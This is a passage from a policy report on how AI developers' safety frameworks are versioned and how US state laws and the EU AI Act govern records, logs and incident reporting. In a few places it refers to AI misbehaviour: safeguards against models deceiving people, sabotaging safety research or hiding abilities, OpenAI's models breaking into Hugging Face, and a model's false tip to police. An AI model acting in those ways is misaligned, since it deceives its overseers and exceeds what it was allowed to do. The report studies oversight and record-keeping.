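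Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Under this arrangement, its February rewrite of the RSP did not by itself require a justification under the act. A regulator could disagree, because the act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The distinction made little practical difference in February, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the same day, but it could matter if the two documents diverge. A customer who relies on a promise should check which document contains it.

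*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act has gone through several versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the changes take effect on 1 January 2027 and align the act with California's law. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the central duty of large developers as implementing, publishing and adhering to frameworks.

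The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with records and dates of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. That would have given investigators the unbroken history that SB 53 does not require. But anyone who quotes that clause as the law taking effect in January may be relying on a stale record. California's narrower five-year rule is probably a better guide to the final act, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that some provisions still differ markedly from California's. New York's Department of Financial Services can also add rules. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by 1 January.

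### GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's Preparedness Framework. In the system card, however, OpenAI said it was taking the precaution of treating the model as High, without "definitive evidence" that it reached the threshold.

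Days later the Midas Project alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI disputed this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

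| | Framework, as the Midas Project reads it | System card |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Status of GPT-5.3-Codex | Reached the High threshold | Treated as High as a precaution |
| Consequence | Safeguards due before release | Safeguards due only if the model also has long-range autonomy |

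The disagreement over whether the model really reached High matters less than which safeguards applied, because OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" anyway. The measures it listed at launch included safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and action against abusive users. Most of these guard mainly against people misusing the model, although monitoring could also catch some misbehaviour by the model itself.

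OpenAI's reading also raises the factual question of whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI says in the same system card that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That may fall short of long-range autonomy, since a model can work for hours while a user directs it. If OpenAI relies on this distinction, it needs a test of autonomy with a stated threshold, and a result for this model.

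The framework was the rule in force on 5 February. The system card, published with the disputed release, was OpenAI's account of how it had applied that rule. The card is evidence of what OpenAI meant, but a dated memo or draft from before the company began testing the model would be much stronger evidence. Because OpenAI calls the framework's wording ambiguous, the public record does not prove either side right.

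Under SB 53, if the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days from the change to publish the modified version and a justification. That deadline would be 7 March if the change took effect on the day of the release. If the card only explained the existing text, this duty did not apply. The act also bans misleading statements about compliance but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, so the ambiguity would help OpenAI defend its statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception in that section. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty.

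Anthropic had a similar problem in April, when readers pointed out that its research threshold could be read as either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic rewrote the sentence, gave the policy a new version number and date, and published a redline of the changes. If OpenAI had done the same before the release, the Midas Project would have had only one text to read.

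A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Midas Project's founder and a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI both thought that one of the models met the framework's definition of "Critical" cybersecurity capability (Fortune, 2026). At that level, OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it continues development. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before (Fortune, 2026). Each time OpenAI assigns a model a risk level, it could record the version of the framework it used, the clause it applied and its reasons, which would make such disputes easier to settle under the existing law.

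## Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Developers decide most of what they record about their safety policies. For "high-risk" AI systems, the EU AI Act specifies which records companies must make and how long they must keep them.

A system can be high-risk under either Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and recognising faces at a distance. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product they cover, such as a medical device or a lift, can be high-risk. The company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is the deployer. If the invented bank were in the EU and lent to private individuals, its loan system would probably be high-risk, with the vendor as provider and the bank as deployer.

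### What applies in December 2026

Companies do not have to comply with most of these duties yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards that explain how to meet them and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, the European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards and guidance were available, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

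| Duty | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 11 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Event logs | 12 | Same |
| Keeping documents for ten years | 18 | Same |
| Keeping logs for at least six months | 19 and 26 | Same |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026, but probably with no effect yet |
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 53 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
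| Obeying orders to retain data | 75a | August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the section that defines them does not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from everything in the Act except its outright bans, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The most natural reading is that no provider has to file an Article 73 report yet.

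A provider needs good version records to claim that exemption, even though the exemption frees it from the duty to keep them. It has to show when it sold the first unit of that model and that the design has not changed since. If it can show both, it can keep selling identical units indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The text of the Act can itself become a stale record when the law is amended. The 2024 text is authentic, but its August 2026 deadline is out of date. The European Commission's *Article 73* page avoids this problem by giving the date of the consolidated text it uses, 27 July 2026, and labelling the passages that the Omnibus added or amended.

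### Technical documentation and event logs

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up technical documentation and then keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, this includes the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, where the training data came from, any changes planned in advance, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also describe the relevant changes it makes over the system's life. With such a file, the bank's inspector could have seen what the vendor had changed since the tested version, 2.1. Under the Omnibus, smaller companies may give the same information in a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to design.

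The Act does not expressly require a provider to keep a copy of each superseded version of a document, so a provider could keep the document up to date by overwriting it. A description of changes can omit a change, as the changelogs of company safety policies have done. A careful provider would save a dated copy of the whole file at every release.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic logging of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

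The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says that logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the software version. It also covers only inputs that produced a match, so if the system failed to recognise a wanted man, the required log would show that it was running but would not include the image of him.

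### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

A provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. On a literal reading, a provider that launched a system in January 2028 could discard the documentation in 2038, even if hospitals were still using the system.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial law requires, which may mean a longer period. If the vendor hosts the system, the deployer may control no logs, leaving the only copy with the company whose product is in question. A deployer can avoid this by requiring regular copies in its contract.

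Disputes often surface more than six months after the logged event. In France, a worker has five years from discovering discrimination to sue an employer. If hiring software rejected an applicant on 10 January 2028, the employer might delete the log on 10 July and receive the claim a year later. The applicant could argue that six months was not an appropriate retention period for a hiring system, but even if that argument succeeded, the log would no longer be available as evidence.

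The same mismatch affects public enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continued, from the date it ended. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft rules would let six kinds of investigative step each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The office could therefore still be investigating long after a company had lawfully deleted its logs.

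To prevent a company from deleting records, the AI Office can order it to retain any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance, much as a court can order a litigant to preserve evidence. The order helps only if the company receives it before deleting the records. During an inspection, officials can also take copies and seal records.

The AI Office must warn a company about fines for incorrect or misleading answers when it makes a simple request. If it makes the request by formal decision, it must also warn about fines for incomplete answers. Corporal Riso's letter to Tesla resembled a simple request. An investigator who needs the whole file should use a decision.

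### Reporting a serious incident

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) notes that an incident can count as serious even if the system led to the harm only indirectly.

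The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they do little to speed up its search of its own logs. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude Haiku's false tip 81 days after the model sent it. The tip was probably not a serious incident under the Act, but a provider that found a reportable incident 70 days after it happened and reported it on day 81 would still meet a 15-day deadline.

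After reporting, the provider has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not do so by altering the system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". This would stop an engineer from quietly running experiments on the only copy of a faulty system, but the limit is narrow:

- The provider has to inform the authorities, but it does not need their permission.
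- The limit applies to the provider, so it would not stop a deployer from resetting the system.
- It covers changes to the system and does not mention the logs.
- It covers investigations. A provider could argue that an urgent repair, such as restoring an earlier prompt, is not an investigation, although the repair could destroy the same evidence.

Providers can meet the purpose of the rule without leaving a dangerous system running. They can switch it off, then copy and hash the checkpoint, prompts, settings and logs before repairing it. The rule would not have covered McGee's Tesla even in Europe, because the Act leaves cars almost entirely to separate vehicle laws.

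### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A provider has to assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". For most Annex III uses, it carries out both assessments itself. Whether a change is substantial depends on two questions:

1. Did the original assessment foresee or plan for the change? If so, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter its intended purpose? Either is enough.

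One of CERRE's illustrations is a system for personnel decisions. In a hypothetical case of this kind, a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. The software's assessment allows monthly retraining as long as the share of women shortlisted stays at or above 90% of the share of men.

| Change | Foreseen? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, after which the ratio is 95% | Yes | Within the planned limit | No |
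| Monthly retraining, after which the ratio is 84% | No, it breaks the planned limit | Probably affects compliance | Probably |
| A new release of the language model inside the software | No | Unknown until the vendor tests it | Depends on the tests |
| A new feature that scores current staff for redundancy | No | New purpose | Yes |

The third change is the hardest to judge. Suppose the vendor tests the new language model on 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men, and the software shortlists 180 women and 220 men. The women's shortlisting rate is 82% of the men's, but the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 98%, so the vendor can't tell whether the new version meets its limit. If the rates were the same with 10,000 applications from each group, the interval would be 77% to 87%, and the vendor would know that the new version broke the limit. The Act sets no numerical limit for bias,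 but the vendor could hardly argue that missing its own limit had no effect on compliance.

A vendor that decides a change is not substantial doesn't have to tell anyone, so it should record the decision, the test results and its reasons the same day. OpenAI should have done this with its argument about o1's unchanged base model. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

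The vendor can only assess changes it knows about. If it rents the language model through an API, the supplier may replace the model without changing its name. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this requirement covers. The vendor should use this agreement to require notice of every model change.

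A customer that makes a substantial modification to an AI system becomes its new provider. The original provider then has to give the customer the documentation it needs, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The customer also inherits any gaps in the original provider's records.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep each model's technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products. Open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models.

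The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. For records, signatories agree to:

- fill in a standard documentation form for each model, update it when the model changes, and keep the previous versions for ten years after the model's release;
- write a safety framework, and give the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time of release;
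- update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions;
- attach to every update of a framework or report a changelog with a version number, the date and the reasons;
- keep records of serious incidents for at least five years.

Signatories must also describe in their frameworks who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This allocation would help an investigator find out who approved a release.

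The Code is stricter on version continuity than the Act's rules for high-risk systems, since it expressly requires signatories to keep old versions. However, the records go to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders still depend on system cards and their own saved copies. The Code also requires protection only against "unintended alterations", which does not cover a company deliberately rewriting its own file.

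By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that its model documentation is adequate. Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties still apply to both companies. In the Omnibus, the European Union described the legal effect of such codes as "limited" and removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal legal act. A signatory can rely on the Code to show how it complies, but signing creates no presumption that it does.

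### Tamper evidence in the Act and the draft standards

The Act's rules are fairly strong on two of the four properties. Signed test reports and version descriptions make documents attributable, although the Act sets no minimum content for most logs. The duty to update documentation and reassess changed systems helps keep the evidence current.

The rules are weaker on authenticity and completeness. The articles on documentation and logging do not require hashes, signatures on log entries, a copy held by an outsider, numbered entries, or comparison with other records. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter them, but the company that keeps the log is not a third party. If the invented bank's vendor deleted a week of entries, the vendor would breach the retention rule, but nothing in these articles would help the inspector notice.

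Technical standards could fill these gaps. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two relevant standards are in preparation.

Under the November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), an organisation must identify its requirements for protecting the integrity of logs ("shall"). The draft only recommends timestamps on log entries ("should"), and it lists checking for tampering among the things that logging "can include". A company could therefore decide that its own integrity requirements were modest and still follow these provisions.

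The draft is more useful on gaps in the logs. One clause covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could reveal that a logger has stopped working. The technical documentation must also specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of log memory. If the bank's vendor blamed its missing week on a full disk, the inspector could compare that explanation with how the documentation says the system handles one.

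The European standard, EN 18229-1, is specific to the Act. A May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on storage and retention, protecting logs, and events that may indicate a substantial modification. A requirement for tamper evidence would fit in the clause on protection. The German engineering association VDE notes that the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, so weak wording in that international standard could affect the European one.

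Both texts are still changing. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. A company that designs its logs from the November 2025 text may already be using an outdated version. The European draft is also numbered inconsistently. Its cover reads 18229-1, but the headings on the inside pages read 18226-1, so someone who saved a single inside page could file it under the wrong standard.

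### Privacy, cost and stricter rules

Data-protection law forbids a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs to, and the Omnibus confirms that this law applies to personal data handled under the AI Act. Logs from hiring software contain career histories, and perhaps details of illnesses and family circumstances. Keeping every applicant's log for ten years would help a few people prove discrimination, but it would expose all the others to the risk of a data breach.

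A company can make its records tamper-evident without keeping people's data for longer. It can add a random value to each entry, hash the two together, and build a chain from those hashes. It can later delete the entry and the random value without breaking the chain. If the hash covered only the entry, somebody who knew the format could guess short entries, such as names, and test each guess against the hash. After the deletion, an auditor could still confirm that an entry had existed and where it stood in the sequence, but could not read it.

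Cost is the other objection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only provided more time and made changes "more cosmetic than real". According to ISO/IEC's draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down. For many businesses, though, storage would be a minor expense. The invented bank received 4,180 applications in a week. At 20 kilobytes each, six months of entries would take up about 2 gigabytes, and ten years about 43, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Staff time, security and legal advice would cost far more. Storage would be a larger expense for a chatbot with billions of conversations, but most chatbots are not high-risk systems.

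The main argument for stricter rules is that the company under investigation usually keeps the evidence. A provider that breaks its logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%. A company with an incriminating log might decide that altering it is worth the risk, especially if nobody is likely to notice.

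Requiring companies to send an outsider a daily hash and entry count would make such changes much easier to detect. The message would contain no personal data and take up less than a kilobyte. It would not reveal events that the software never logged, or help an applicant who sues after the log is gone. To help with such claims, lawmakers could require longer retention only for challenged decisions, which would intrude on far fewer people than keeping everything. The case for daily hashes is stronger than the case for longer retention of all logs, and the standards bodies could still add the hashes to EN 18229-1 before the logging duties begin in December 2027.
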